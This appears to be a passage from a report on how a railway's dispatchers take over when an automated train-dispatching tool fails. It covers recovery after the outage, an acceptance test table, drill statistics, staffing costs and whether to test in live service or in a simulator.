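At 22:00, with only 12 trains an hour running, the supervisor returns the southern half to the tool. The northern half follows an hour later. One dispatcher stays ready to hold the trains again, and the railway puts a third dispatcher on duty for the next evening's peak. People who have just got the automation back are not yet working normally. In the London simulation, controllers searched the screen more and faster after the aircraft labels returned than they had before the failure. They may have been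 catching up, or they may have trusted the display less.

### The acceptance test

The railway should test this workflow before relying on the tool at peak times. An ordinary demonstration could easily leave out any of the conditions in the table.

| Condition | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced failure | Stop the tool during a simulator session booked for something else | The dispatcher holds trains within 60 seconds of the alarm |
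| Missing data | Freeze some positions and disable the alarm | The dispatcher notices within three minutes and stops using them |
| Night staffing | Leave one dispatcher on duty and the engineer at home | No train stands in the tunnel for more than ten minutes, and the right engineer joins within half an hour |
| Simultaneous requests | Have three drivers, a station and the fire service call within a minute | The dispatcher deals with the most urgent call first and leaves nobody waiting more than two minutes |
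| Slow performers | Score every dispatcher's first attempt | The slowest can keep up at the manual limit |
| Period without AI | Run for ten hours, including a change of shift | Delays and errors do not rise as the hours pass or after the new shift arrives |

Some tests should combine these conditions, such as missing data on a night when a storm has closed a line. Tests should also score the supervisor, who decides how many trains may enter. *Air Traffic Controllers' Control Strategies in the Terminal Area Under Off-Nominal Conditions*, a simulation of disrupted arrivals, also focused on the supervisor's role, because the supervisor managed the schedules and helped the controllers.

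Testing for ten hours matters because it includes a shift change, which a one-hour drill would miss. The second shift takes over a timetable that the first shift made by hand, and its dispatchers know why Train 207 is on the wrong platform only if somebody wrote down the reason.

Twenty dispatchers could complete 60 drills by doing three each, one more than the 59 needed earlier. But the second and third attempts would be easier, because people learn from the first. If the railway counted only first attempts, 20 successes would show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 14 per cent of takeovers fail, which falls short of the 5 per cent target. Using a different, unfamiliar failure each time would make the later attempts more informative, though still not quite as informative as first attempts.

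### Cost and live service

If each of the 60 drills takes five people two hours, the programme needs 600 hours of staff time, roughly a third of one full-time job for a year. The railway also has to find people to cover the shifts. Staff at one centre in the Eurocontrol interviews said they had just enough people to fill every working position, so managers found it difficult to release anyone for the simulator. A company with no spare staff may need to hire more people before it can run the drills.

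Rail operators should test peak-hour failures in a simulator. If a live test cut the service from 60 trains an hour to 36, and each train carried 500 people, 12,000 passengers an hour would have to wait or find another way home. A surprise live test could also coincide with a real emergency, and dispatchers would then have to work out which problems were real.

The railway can run the ten-hour test in live service on a Sunday without cancelling any trains, because the 24 trains it runs an hour are below the manual limit. Staff should know the date, and the supervisor should end the test if a train stands in the tunnel for five minutes or an unrelated incident begins. This test measures how well staff keep the service going, but the railway has to use the simulator to test whether they can cope with the sudden change at the peak. Staff can do smaller checks as part of ordinary work. For example,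 controllers at one European centre practised on their backup telephone system twice a month.

If the railway fails the test, it can still use the tool with less traffic or more staff. A third dispatcher at the peak would raise the manual limit from 36 trains an hour to 54, provided the railway could divide the area into three without adding work at the boundaries. The railway could then compare the cost of that dispatcher with the benefit of losing six trains an hour instead of 24 whenever the tool fails.
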